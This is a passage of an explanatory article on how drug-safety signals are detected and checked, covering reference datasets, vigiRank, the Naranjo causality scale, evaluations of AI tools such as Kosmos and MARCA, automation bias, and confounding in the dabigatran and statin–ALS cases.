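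Signals that academics publish get even less follow-up. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, collected 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs from papers that used the methods behind alerts. In June 2023 they searched for later studies and found none that confirmed any of the 56. For one signal, miscarriage with antiviral drugs, a later study had found no link between the drugs and poor birth outcomes. Other papers had cited the original studies a median of seven times, but none had tested the signals in detail.

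The PPV of these papers cannot be assumed to be zero, because almost nobody had checked the signals and some were less than two years old at the time of the search. The same group had earlier followed 63 published case reports of suspected reactions. After almost six years, 52 had not been evaluated in detail, and controlled studies had supported three. So 3 out of 63 is only a lower bound on the share of reports that were right.

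### Testing the algorithms against harms that people already know

Because most alerts are never confirmed or ruled out, researchers usually score an algorithm against a reference set, a list of drug-event pairs they believe to be true or false. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) used such a list to test whether statistical methods could have flagged harms before people did. The agency's annual reports still cite this study as evidence that these methods can.

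The study covered 191 products and used the reports that EudraVigilance had received up to March 2007. It counted an alert when a product-reaction pair had at least three reports and the lower end of the PRR's 95% confidence interval was above 1. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators had added 532 reactions to the products' official descriptions. The study used the 405 medically important ones as the harms that alerts should find.

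| When the statistics flagged the harm | Harms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the usual methods | 217 | 54% |
| After the usual methods | 79 | 20% |
| Not during the study | 109 | 27% |

The statistics flagged 217 harms early, by an average of 2.45 years. Patients would probably have gained less time than that, because the average leaves out the 188 harms that the statistics flagged late or not at all, and because an alert only starts an investigation, which takes time and may lead nowhere at first. The researchers found a clear explanation for 111 of the 188 failures. They recommended using statistics to supplement the established methods, not replace them.

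The search also produced 1,561 alerts that would have needed assessment, or 7.2 for each harm caught early. The invented AI system, by comparison, produces 11 findings for each real one. Some of the remaining alerts may have been real harms that nobody had recognised by March 2007, so the 7.2 doesn't exactly measure PPV. The study also can't count harms that went undetected by both people and statistical methods, so its sensitivity figures apply only to harms that people eventually found.

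PROTECT, the European research consortium, ran a larger comparison with 15 algorithms, 220 products and seven databases. No algorithm was best everywhere, and increasing sensitivity often reduced precision, as Hammad and colleagues describe. Examining reports separately by patients' age and country worked better than adjusting for those factors in a single overall score, according to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*.

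PROTECT also found that precision falls as a drug gets older. Hammad and colleagues attribute this to more varied patients and reports, publicity, and competition from other drugs' reports. A simpler cause is probably also involved, since the easiest harms get found first. Suppose the invented AI system searched again with fresh data and ignored the pairs it had already reported. Only 40 real effects would remain among 19,343 pairs. The system would report 24 real effects and 579 false ones, so its PPV would drop from 9% to 4% even with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

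Even the figures for the first search may be too optimistic. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* (Coste, Wong and colleagues, 2022) reviewed methods for searching health records, which is what the invented system does. Most tests reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen true pair higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In studies that compared several methods on many pairs, average AUCs mostly ranged from about 0.47 to 0.81, and the highest average in any study was 0.86.

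If the scores of true and false pairs follow bell curves of equal width, 60% sensitivity with a 3% false-alarm rate corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93, which is higher than any of those averages. A method with an AUC of 0.81 and the same false-alarm rate would find only about 26 of the 100 real effects, and about 4% of its findings would be real. The review's literature search ended in July 2021, so newer systems may well do better. But AUC doesn't depend on how rare true pairs are, so even a method with an excellent AUC can have a low PPV when true pairs are rare.

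### How a reference set can flatter a method

The PPV that a method achieves on a reference set depends on the mix of true and false pairs in the set. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (Kefala, Painter and colleagues, 2026) describes several such sets. One of the most cited comes from OMOP, an American research project, and has 165 true pairs and 234 false ones, covering four conditions such as acute liver injury and heart attack. On that set, the hypothetical AI system would report about 99 true pairs and 7 false ones, for a PPV of 93%. Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate would be the same as in the search where its PPV was 9%. A reviewer could therefore learn almost nothing about the 657 findings from the 93%, even though the figure would be correct.

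Reference sets also tend to leave out the hard cases. For one set about children's medicines, experts reviewed 256 pairs, classified 37 as true and 90 as false, and could not classify the other 129. Testing a method on the 127 classified pairs does not show how well it handles unclear ones, and a real search would include many of those.

Testing a method on well-known harms can also make it look better than it is. Loke and colleagues describe two attempts to compare reporting ratios with better evidence. One started with a random selection of drugs, compared reporting ratios for 125 adverse effects of six of them with the results of systematic reviews, and found only a weak correlation. The other chose 15 harms with enough evidence for European regulators to act, and found that reporting ratios tracked the results of observational studies. The second result is fair evidence that reporting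 ratios work for strong, established harms, but people need help with harms that are weaker or less established.

### Why the date of a discovery matters

A test can also make an algorithm look better than it is by including reports from after people discovered the harm. When a regulator announces a harm, doctors start to look for it and report it more often. Take the invented drug from the PRR example, which needed seven reports of an event to raise an alert. Suppose it had five when the regulator warned doctors, and 30 more arrived in the following year. An algorithm that searches all 35 reports will easily flag the pair, and a test that includes the later reports will count this as a success, even though the algorithm missed the harm before the warning, when an alert would have been useful.

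To prevent this, a tester must know when each harm became official and remove all later reports. Many reference sets lack those dates. SIDER, a collection of about 140,000 drug-reaction pairs from drug labels, has none, and nobody has updated it since 2015.

Kefala and colleagues built a dated set of drug-event pairs from 17,763 versions of the official product information for medicines that the EU authorises centrally, going back to 1995. A language model, DeepSeek V3, extracted the listed reactions from each version, and a program recorded when each reaction first appeared. The set has 110,823 pairs for medicines still on the market. Two researchers checked the extractions from the latest versions by hand and found the model 95.1% accurate. They then added the reactions it had missed, which were its most common error.

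Only the 28,289 pairs that regulators added after the medicine went on sale are useful for testing early detection. The rest, about three quarters of the set, were already in the product information by then, before patients outside trials could have sent in many reports. The recorded dates are somewhat late because they mark when a change became official, which can be months after regulators first identified the signal, so a careful tester would cut off the data before those dates. The set lists only reactions that regulators accepted, so testers can use it to measure sensitivity and earliness but need a separate list of false pairs to measure false alarms.

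Scoring an algorithm against drug labels is circular, and dates do not solve this larger problem. Kefala and colleagues describe their set as independent of the spontaneous reports that detection algorithms search. That is hard to accept, because according to EMA, the evidence for about 85% of the signals that the EU committee assessed in 2025 included data from EudraVigilance, which collects such reports. The share was higher in 2024.

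### Kosmos and the hindsight problem in AI

Some AI developers have measured accuracy more directly than drug regulators do. Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset, reads related papers and writes a report on what it finds. Its developers, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, asked independent scientists to judge 102 statements from its reports (*Kosmos*, 2025). The scientists judged 79.4% accurate, but the rate varied widely by type of statement.

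| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine evidence | 57.9% |

The last row matters most because a new scientific claim is usually an interpretation. It is also the least certain row. Judging from the percentages, only 19 of the 102 statements were interpretations, and 11 of those were accurate, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%.

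This check resembles a PPV because people judged each item in a sample of the system's output, but it counts statements rather than discoveries. A report with 20 correct routine statements and one false headline claim would score 95%. A statement about data analysis may also count as accurate only because the analysis gives the number in the report. In the invented example, a scientist with access to the hospital records could reproduce all 657 excesses exactly, even though 597 of them are not real effects.

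The developers also describe seven discoveries, three of which match findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos did not access while it ran. This is a much better test than rediscovering something from a textbook. However, if a preprint appeared before the underlying language model finished training, the model may have learned the result from its training data. An unpublished manuscript largely removes that risk.

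Hindsight can also enter through the people who set up the test. A scientist who already knows that a dataset contains an interesting result may choose that dataset, clean it in a way that suits the result, and ask a question that points towards it. The system then searches where the odds of success are far better than 1 to 199. A rediscovery under those conditions is evidence of sensitivity, but it doesn't show how many false claims the system would make about datasets with nothing to find.

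A fairer test would copy the design of the dated reference set. Developers would use a model whose training data ended on a known date, give it only data from before that date, and keep every claim it made, including those about datasets nobody expected to be interesting. Independent scientists would then score the claims against later evidence. The 28,289 dated drug harms could be part of such a test, but only for models trained on text from before the harms became public. Kefala and colleagues have put their whole dataset online, so future language models may learn the answers from it.

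## Choosing which alerts to examine and reading the cases

Most alerts are false, and drug-safety teams don't have enough specialists to investigate them all, so they have to choose which to read first. They generally consider how strong the evidence is, whether the harm is new, and how much damage it would do if real. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), staff prioritize signals that could have a large effect on patients or public health, or that could change whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks.

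A weak alert can therefore deserve attention before a strong one. Suppose one alert has a 5% chance of being real and, if real, means 2,000 cases of liver failure, while another has a 50% chance and means 20 cases. The weak alert represents 100 expected cases and the strong one 10. Staff usually set aside pairs that are already in the product information, because another warning helps little if doctors already know about the harm. The exception is when the reports suggest something new, such as a more severe form of the reaction.

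EMA keeps a list of "designated medical events", serious conditions that medicines often cause. According to its *Signal management* page, the agency and the member states look closely at reports of these events even when there is no statistical excess.

### Ranking alerts by the quality of their reports

Seriousness and novelty do not help anyone tell a true alert from a false one. Reporting ratios help a little, but they count a one-line report and a detailed case history equally. In 2014 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre began searching VigiBase with a model called vigiRank, which also takes account of what the reports contain. It scores each drug-event pair on five features:

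- how many reports are nearly complete, with details such as the dose, the patient's age and the time between the drug and the event
- how many include a written account of the case
- how many arrived in the last three years, with a penalty if there are few
- how many countries have more reports of the pair than expected
- whether the pair is disproportionately reported, either overall or within a subgroup such as an age group

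Each extra report of the same kind adds less to the score, so a pair with very many reports does not automatically rank first. Scores run from 0.011 to 0.34. A pair with a high reporting ratio and nothing else in its favour gets 0.023, near the bottom. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) gives a fictional example of a pair that scores 0.19 with only eight reports. Three are nearly complete, three are recent, three include a written account, and four countries have an excess of reports.

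The developers built the model from 264 possible harms that European regulators had investigated in the early 2000s and 5,280 randomly chosen pairs with no similar reaction in the product information. They used only reports dated through 2004. On pairs left out of the fitting, vigiRank had an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.736 for the IC and 0.707 for counting reports. vigiRank improved on the IC by more than the IC improved on counting, but none of the three came close to a perfect ranking. EMA already knew about 146 of the 264 possible harms by the end of 2004, so this was only partly a test of early detection.

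A report that gives the time to onset raises the vigiRank score, whether or not that time is plausible. The developers also tried including facts that clinicians value highly, such as whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug, but the final model gave them no weight. They suspect that the coded database entries are unreliable for cases in which a patient restarted the drug. Without these facts, the HIV drug nelfinavir and a skin reaction called erythema multiforme ranked near the bottom, although five reports described the reaction subsiding after the patient stopped the drug. But vigiRank gave high ranks to two possible harms of the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel that had no excess of reports.

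Caster and colleagues then compared the model's first round of real use, in May 2014, with the centre's results from 2009 to 2013, when staff relied on the IC. Both groups consisted of pairs of a new drug and a serious event, with at most 30 reports per pair. A pair counted as a signal if experts decided to send a written warning about it to the countries in the WHO programme.

| | vigiRank | IC alone |
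|---|---|---|
| Pairs that staff assessed | 194 | 1,592 |
| Pairs sent on for in-depth review | 18 (9.3%) | 215 (13.5%) |
| Pairs that became signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
| Assessments per signal | 32 | 84 |

The comparison probably overstates vigiRank's advantage. Staff started at the top of its list and stopped after 194 pairs, while the older figures include every pair whose IC025 had risen above zero for the first time. The top of almost any sensible ranking will contain a higher share of signals than the whole list, and Caster and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain. A fairer comparison would have used the 194 pairs with the highest IC scores. Six signals are also so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. Because staff did not assess the pairs further down, we can't tell from the study how many real harms vigiRank ranked too low.

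Still, the prospective result agrees in direction with the retrospective one, and vigiRank could save experts a lot of time. In-depth reviewers needed about three cases to find a signal with vigiRank, compared with about eleven without it.

### What specialists look for in the cases

Before reading the cases, a specialist removes duplicates, since a patient, a doctor and a drug company may all report the same case. In the invented example from the alert calculations, a drug had 12 reports of an event and needed seven to pass the ROR threshold. If the 12 reports came from six patients, each reported twice, the drug should not have triggered an alert.

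Finding duplicates by hand is very hard in a large database. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of a million reports have a duplicate, only about one in 10 million possible pairs of reports is a match. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a program called vigiMatch, which adds points when details in two reports agree and subtracts points when they differ. Pairs that score above a threshold are treated as suspected duplicates.

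The specialist then considers whether the drug could have caused the event in each patient. The timing has to be plausible. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, usually starts within minutes or hours of exposure, while a tumour found three days after the first dose must have been there already. Improvement after stopping the drug, called a positive dechallenge, supports the suspicion, although many illnesses get better anyway. A positive rechallenge, in which the event returns when the patient takes the drug again, is much stronger evidence, but it is rare for serious harms because few doctors would knowingly repeat them. The specialist also looks for other explanations, such as another drug, an earlier illness or the disease under treatment.

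A few good cases can sometimes be enough to attribute a harm to a drug. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, came under suspicion after a handful of patients developed a brain infection called PML. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024), regulators attributed the infection to the drug because PML is very rare, natalizumab could plausibly suppress the immune system, and the patients carried the virus that causes PML.

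Case reading is much less useful for common illnesses. If a drug raises the number of heart attacks from 10 to 13 per 1,000 patients, three of the 13 patients would not have had one without the drug, but their records may look no different from those of the other ten. A specialist could read all 13 cases and learn almost nothing about the drug. The same problem affects any claim an AI makes about a small average effect, because the effect is visible only in the total. Reading individual examples may expose bad data, but it can't show whether the claim is true.

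### Scoring a single case

Specialists have tried to make these judgments more consistent. The best-known method is the Naranjo scale, published in 1981, which has ten questions:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier conclusive reports link the drug to the reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug? | +1 | 0 |
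| 4. Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse with a higher dose, or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted this way to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 |

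An unknown answer scores 0. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

In the WHO-UMC system, the assessor uses written descriptions to pick a category, from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", rather than adding up points. For example, an event is rated no higher than "possible" if the patient's illness or another drug could also explain it. Two further categories cover reports with too little information.

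Missing information severely limits both methods. A report that omits the treatment dates and what happened after the patient stopped the drug will usually get a Naranjo score no higher than 4, or "possible", even if the reaction is well known, has no other apparent cause and shows up on a laboratory test. A new reaction also does not get the point given for earlier reports, so the scale gives slightly lower scores to the cases that signal detection is meant to find.

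Experts also disagree when they have the same information. In one FDA study that Ball and colleagues describe, three experts judged whether a drug had caused the event in each report. After the researchers grouped the five possible answers into two categories (at least possible, and unlikely or impossible to assess), all three experts agreed on 61% of the reports. On the other 39%, two agreed and one dissented, so two experts picked at random would agree on about 74% of all reports. Even if an AI tool learned to copy one expert perfectly, it could be wrong about a quarter of the time by another expert's standard.

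### What "validated" and "confirmed" mean in the EU

Regulators can take a signal further without being certain that the drug harmed any one patient. In the EU, staff first "validate" the signal by checking whether there is enough evidence of a possible new harm to justify more work. They count the cases left after removing duplicates, and how many of those have plausible timing, a positive dechallenge or rechallenge, or no obvious alternative cause. They also consider the reporting ratio, whether the cases resemble one another, whether higher doses produce more harm, whether there is a plausible mechanism, and how many people take the drug.

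A validated signal then goes to a designated reviewer from a member state or the drug-safety committee, who has 30 days to decide whether the committee should look at it. If the reviewer says yes, EMA calls the signal "confirmed". This means only that the signal has been accepted for assessment, and the committee may still find the evidence too weak.

The term "refuted" is misleading in the opposite direction, because EMA uses it when the assessment could not establish a causal link "at that point in time". A refuted signal may be a coincidence, or it may be a real harm with too few good cases to establish the link. It would therefore be wrong to train or test an AI system on these labels as if "confirmed" meant true and "refuted" meant false.

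### Why FDA reviewers accepted one AI tool and not another

The FDA has tried AI for finding duplicates and judging causality. Its safety reviewers tested the duplicate finder on their own cases over six months, and most said they were likely to keep using it. The tool compared many of the same details that they did and also extracted information from the written accounts. One reviewer said that it found duplicates "I would have missed", and others called it a good second check.

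The reviewers were much more sceptical of a tool that predicted whether the drug had caused the event. It did not use outside knowledge, such as what an experienced clinician knows about the patient's other medicines, and it sometimes relied on features that people don't use. The reviewers worried that it would discard an important report. It would also have saved them little work, because they would still have had to assess every case.

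Ball and colleagues explain the difference partly through trust and familiarity, but the two tasks also differ in how easily people can check the answer. A reviewer can compare two suspected duplicates and see whether they describe the same patient, but has no equally quick way to check a verdict on causality, and experts often disagree about those verdicts. The reviewers' caution was therefore reasonable, even if some of it came from unfamiliarity with machine learning.

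Other causality tools have scored better in tests. CIOMS describes one that a drug company trained on 50,000 cases and tested on another 20,000. It identified 90% of the drug-event pairs that the company's medical experts had judged causal, and the experts agreed with 78% of its causal classifications. But its inputs included the original reporter's opinion on causality and whether the label already listed the event, so it may be much better at reproducing familiar judgments than at recognising new harms.

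### MARCA and the limits of agreement with experts

Language models can read the written parts of a case and look up background knowledge, which should address some of the FDA reviewers' complaints. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) divided the Naranjo assessment among four AI agents. One searched for up to three relevant articles, another checked the drug's label, and a third decided whether the event was something a doctor could observe. The fourth used the case details and the article summary to write a causality assessment.

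The researchers tested MARCA on 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 FAERS reports. A junior assessor had scored these pairs by hand and a senior expert had reviewed the scores. The final categories matched for 79.4% of the pairs:

| Experts' category | MARCA: doubtful | MARCA: possible | MARCA: probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful (867) | 765 | 100 | 2 |
| Possible (685) | 195 | 470 | 20 |
| Probable (10) | 0 | 4 | 6 |

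That is higher than the 72% achieved in the best earlier test of a language model using the Naranjo scale, though the cases were different. It is less impressive given that always answering "doubtful" would have matched the experts 55.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.59.

The last column matters most for triage, since a busy team would start with the cases MARCA rated "probable". The experts agreed with only six of those 28 ratings. MARCA also put four of the experts' ten "probable" cases in a lower category. These numbers are too small to give a reliable error rate, but they show that the 79.4% is a poor guide to how well MARCA identifies "probable" cases.

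MARCA did worst at judging whether something else could have caused the event. It matched the experts on 85.4% of the pairs, but its kappa was only 0.27. It gave a lower score than the experts on 205 pairs and a higher one on 23, so it flagged alternative causes more often than they did. Lopez and colleagues rightly point out that this doesn't show whether MARCA or the experts were correct.

On five other questions the agreement was 100%, but only because every answer was 0. The reports had nothing about restarting the drug, blood levels, changes in dose or earlier reactions, and no language model could recover those missing facts by reasoning. Only 16 of the 1,562 pairs earned a point for improvement after the patient stopped the drug. The researchers generated the case summaries from coded fields in FDA's downloadable files, so FDA's own reviewers, who can read the full written accounts,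 would have more information.

The study also did not test MARCA working alone. The agents wrote explanations, and the junior assessor turned those into scores. The same assessor had apparently helped produce the reference scores, and remembering them could have inflated the agreement. In addition, a single report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs, nearly a quarter of the test.

One test provides very weak evidence that giving the agents examples of experts' earlier answers would help on new cases. Among 60 pairs chosen because MARCA had disagreed with the experts, agreement on the question about objective evidence rose from 18% to 100% when the agents had the examples. But the examples came from other reports in the same test set, and MARCA answered this question by classifying the event's name, so an expert's answer for the same event in another report could have supplied the answer. The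 researchers also could not trace the saved scores to the original runs.

### Human oversight and the risk of deferring to machines

CIOMS distinguishes several ways people can supervise such tools. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision. With a "human on the loop", people help design the system and monitor how it runs, but do not approve each result. "Human in command" refers to broader control, including the choice not to use AI.

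How much of a tool's output people can check depends on how they use it. When FDA reviewers run the duplicate finder on a set of cases, they can check each match and overrule it. The software also processes the whole database daily, and nobody can check all of that output. CIOMS reports that this wider use did not yet have a solid quality-assurance plan, and that no one had investigated how it would affect the search for signals.

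Having a person check every result is no guarantee either. CIOMS warns of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's wrong answer because they trust the machine. Language models increase the risk because their mistakes can be coherent and convincing. Better performance can also make checking harder, since people are more likely to miss errors when they are very rare. A reviewer may also reject a correct result because it is unexpected, which is a particular danger with machine-found claims because the unexpected results are the valuable ones.

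CIOMS suggests countering automation bias by planting false results in training exercises to see whether reviewers catch them. It also recommends starting with extensive human checks and reducing them only as the system proves reliable. One company launched a translation tool for side-effect reports in 2021, with a person checking every translation. Fewer than 10% of translations now need correction, and the company is considering checking only a sample.

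A random sample can miss rare errors. If one translation in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one. By the rule of three, a checker would need to sample about 3,000 translations for a 95% chance, and would still have to notice the mistake.

CIOMS also wants organisations to test the person and the machine together, but people in drug safety have little experience of this. Experts already know about past signals, so a historical test cannot show how they would have reacted at the time. The answers of experts working alone are also a poor standard if the team is meant to do better than them. This second problem is at least as serious for AI claims that no person can reproduce.

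On its page for Working Group XIV, which wrote the report, CIOMS warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value people add. The temptation to automate for those reasons alone will grow with the number of alerts and papers.

### When claims arrive faster than people can check them

Anyone can download the FDA's reports, and a reporting ratio needs only four counts, so researchers have published a rapidly growing number of disproportionality studies, many with dozens of alerts. *Generational safety profiles of BTK inhibitors*, a study of a class of cancer drugs, ranks its alerts partly by the number of reports and the strength of the statistics, so the counts that raised the alerts also affect their ranking.

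Regulators could not follow up every alert from studies like these. The oritavancin study by Xie and colleagues produced 48 alerts, so similar studies for each of 1,000 drugs would produce about 48,000. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, and at that rate they would need about 40 years to review them all.

One response has been to ask for better papers. In 2024 an international group of experts published READUS-PV, a checklist with 32 recommendations for the main text of a disproportionality study. It covers, among other things, how the researchers chose the drugs and events, how they handled duplicates, and what the results can't show. Fusaroli and colleagues found gaps of this kind in published papers. A completed checklist makes a weak study easier to recognise, but someone still has to read the study, and a fully reported analysis can still be uninformative.

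Another response is to limit submissions. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, capped each submitter at two papers a month. In "Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI" (October 2026), arXiv described the cap as a temporary response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with very little substance. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to "Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap" (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

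A cap is easy to enforce and doesn't require anyone to judge quality, so it treats an author's third important discovery of the month the same as a third trivial one. Because it limits each person's submissions rather than the total, it also can't prevent a surge from many people submitting one or two papers each.

### Can AI sort claims for people?

An alternative is to let AI choose which claims deserve an expert's time. Baig, Joren and Benton tested a version of this in "TASTE" (August 2026) by asking models to choose the proposal that experts had preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that humans would do so 77% of the time.

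Someone flipping a coin for 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. The highest of several scores also tends to be partly luck. Newer models did no better in Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE". They scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra fell below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean that a model is worse than guessing.

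These results are a good reason not to let current models decide alone which research proposals people see. They are weaker evidence about sorting scientific claims in general. A proposal has no result yet, so the models had to predict experts' preferences, and the experts may have been wrong about which project would succeed. The 77% estimate for humans suggests they often disagree.

VigiRank is much simpler than any of these models, but it had a more useful target. Its developers could look back at harms that regulators had thought worth investigating and see what the early reports had in common. Developers of AI tools for science could do something similar with old claims that other researchers have since tested, taking the same precautions against hindsight as with a dated reference set.

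A team that already uses a sorting tool can check it by reading a random sample of the claims it ranked low. If none of 100 such claims is worth pursuing, the rule of three puts the true share below about 3%. A pile of 10,000 rejected claims could still contain as many as 300 good ones.

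## Looking for confounding and distorted reporting

A pattern can be too strong to be due to chance, rest on genuine cases and still mislead, because something other than the drug produced it. A larger database makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't fix this problem. If the people who take a drug were already more likely to bleed, ten times as many records will produce the same wrong estimate with a narrower confidence interval.

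### How a harmless drug can look harmful

The illness a drug treats may cause the event. Sucralfate treats stomach ulcers, and ulcers bleed, so people taking sucralfate will have more stomach bleeding than other people even if the drug never causes any. Specialists call this confounding by indication.

An undiagnosed disease can also lead to a prescription. A slow bleed in the stomach makes a patient anaemic, and the doctor prescribes iron. When a hospital finds the bleed a month later, the records show the iron first. To a specialist reading the case, the timing would seem consistent with the iron causing the bleed, although the bleed started first. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) names both sucralfate and an iron supplement among drugs likely to appear to cause bleeding for such reasons.

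Doctors may prescribe one of two similar drugs more often to sicker patients. For example, celecoxib and diclofenac are both painkillers, but doctors tend to give celecoxib to frailer people. A simple comparison will then make celecoxib look worse on many outcomes that neither drug affects.

The fourth problem is that side effects may be reported more often for one drug than for another. Suppose a new drug and an old one each cause 1,000 serious bleeds in a year. If doctors report 10% of the bleeds on the new drug and 1% of those on the old one, regulators will receive 100 reports about the new drug and 10 about the old one. Publicity and official warnings can produce such a gap by prompting more reports, an effect specialists call stimulated reporting.

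Researchers can partly correct for each of these biases. They can compare two drugs for the same illness, ignore events that come soon after the first prescription, match patients on how sick they were, or count events in medical records instead of waiting for reports. But someone has to suspect the bias first, and the records have to contain the information needed to remove it.

### Dabigatran and the surge in bleeding reports

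Dabigatran, sold as Pradaxa, prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. The main alternative was warfarin, which doctors had used for over 50 years. Both drugs make blood clot less easily, so both can cause bleeding. In RE-LY, a trial of 18,000 patients, major bleeding was about equally common on the two drugs.

FDA approved dabigatran in October 2010, and many reports of serious and fatal bleeding soon followed. The European Medicines Agency said that by 6 November 2011, the EU's database held 256 reports of fatal bleeding from around the world. In 2011, FDA received more safety reports about dabigatran than about any other drug, according to a blog post from the medical journal NEJM.

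FDA's *Safety review of post-market reports of serious bleeding events* (2011) explained why the agency could not simply compare bleeding reports for dabigatran with those for warfarin. Warfarin was well known to cause bleeding, so few people reported it. Dabigatran was new, and about 371,000 Americans had received it from pharmacies by August 2011.

FDA therefore used insurance claims from Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version of its Sentinel system, to calculate actual bleeding rates. FDA's *Update on the risk for serious bleeding events with the anticoagulant Pradaxa* (2012) reported that among new users, bleeding in the gut was 1.6 to 2.2 times as common with warfarin as with dabigatran, and bleeding inside the skull was 2.1 to 3.0 times as common, depending on the analysis.

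Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013) set out FDA's interpretation in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, calling the surge in bleeding reports "a salient example of stimulated reporting" (quoted in Journal Watch, 2013). In their main comparison, there were 1.6 gut bleeds per 100,000 days of dabigatran use and 3.5 per 100,000 days of warfarin use, a ratio of 0.46.

This first comparison did not adjust for age, other illnesses or any other difference between the two groups of patients, and no one had checked the diagnosis codes against medical records. FDA acknowledged both limits at the time and had already planned better studies.

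The missing adjustment mattered. *Controlling Confounding in a Study of Oral Anticoagulants* followed 79,265 people who started dabigatran or warfarin. Those who started dabigatran tended to be younger, with healthier kidneys and less past stomach bleeding. While patients stayed on treatment, there were 48 major bleeds per 1,000 person-years with dabigatran and 78 with warfarin. Among people who had started warfarin in an earlier period, the rate was only 61. The people starting warfarin had since become older and sicker, as one would expect if doctors were now giving many of the healthier patients dabigatran.

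FDA (2014) then announced the results of a much larger study of patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. The researchers used each patient's age, illnesses, other medicines and similar details to estimate the probability that the patient would start dabigatran. They paired each dabigatran user with a warfarin user who had nearly the same probability, which gave about 67,000 pairs. The table gives events per 1,000 person-years. A hazard ratio above 1 means the event was more common with dabigatran.

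| | Dabigatran | Warfarin | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major bleeding in the gut | 34.2 | 26.5 | 1.28 (1.14–1.44) |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 3.3 | 9.6 | 0.34 (0.26–0.46) |
| All major bleeding | 42.7 | 43.9 | 0.97 (0.88–1.07) |
| Stroke from a clot | 11.3 | 13.9 | 0.80 (0.67–0.96) |
| Death | 32.6 | 37.8 | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) |

The result for gut bleeding had reversed, and the randomised trials support the new direction. The NHS's *A Comparison of Results* describes a pooled analysis in which gut bleeding was 1.41 times as common with dabigatran as with warfarin. Trials assign the drug at random, so doctors cannot favour one drug for healthier patients.

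FDA was probably right that the reports exaggerated the overall danger, since major bleeding was about equally common with either drug in both RE-LY and the Medicare study. But its first comparison was wrong about gastrointestinal bleeding. A harm can be heavily over-reported and still be real, so evidence of stimulated reporting is not a reason to close a signal.

Even the Medicare study left some doubt, because its records did not include aspirin bought without a prescription or the blood tests that show how well doctors were managing warfarin. A second study, which Managed Healthcare Executive reported a few days after the full version of the FDA study appeared, found more major bleeding with dabigatran overall, not just in the gut.

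### Statins and ALS

In 2007 the WHO programme raised a signal that long-term use of statins, which lower cholesterol, might cause an illness resembling amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). ALS is a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found no link, according to *The role of statins in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*.

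Nobody has established why the reports suggested a link between statins and ALS. ALS mostly affects people in middle age or later, who are also the most likely to take statins. Statins are also well known for causing muscle complaints, so a doctor who sees a patient on a statin become weak has reason to suspect the drug and report the case. Either the overlap in age or this readiness to report could produce an excess of ALS reports for statins, even if the drugs have no effect on the disease.

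The question is not completely settled. *Lipid Metabolism and Statin Therapy in Neurodegenerative Diseases* describes one study in which statin users had less ALS and a genetic analysis that pointed to harm. The genetic analysis, *Mendelian Randomization Analysis Reveals Statins Potentially Increase Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Risk*, found that people whose genes made them more likely to be on a statin had slightly higher odds of ALS (odds ratio 1.085). This is weak evidence against the drugs, because genes that lead to a statin prescription presumably do so partly by causing high cholesterol or heart disease, so the analysis can still be confounded by indication. Cholesterol differences due to the gene for the enzyme that statins block had no clear link with ALS, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

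### Measuring bias with pairs that have no causal link

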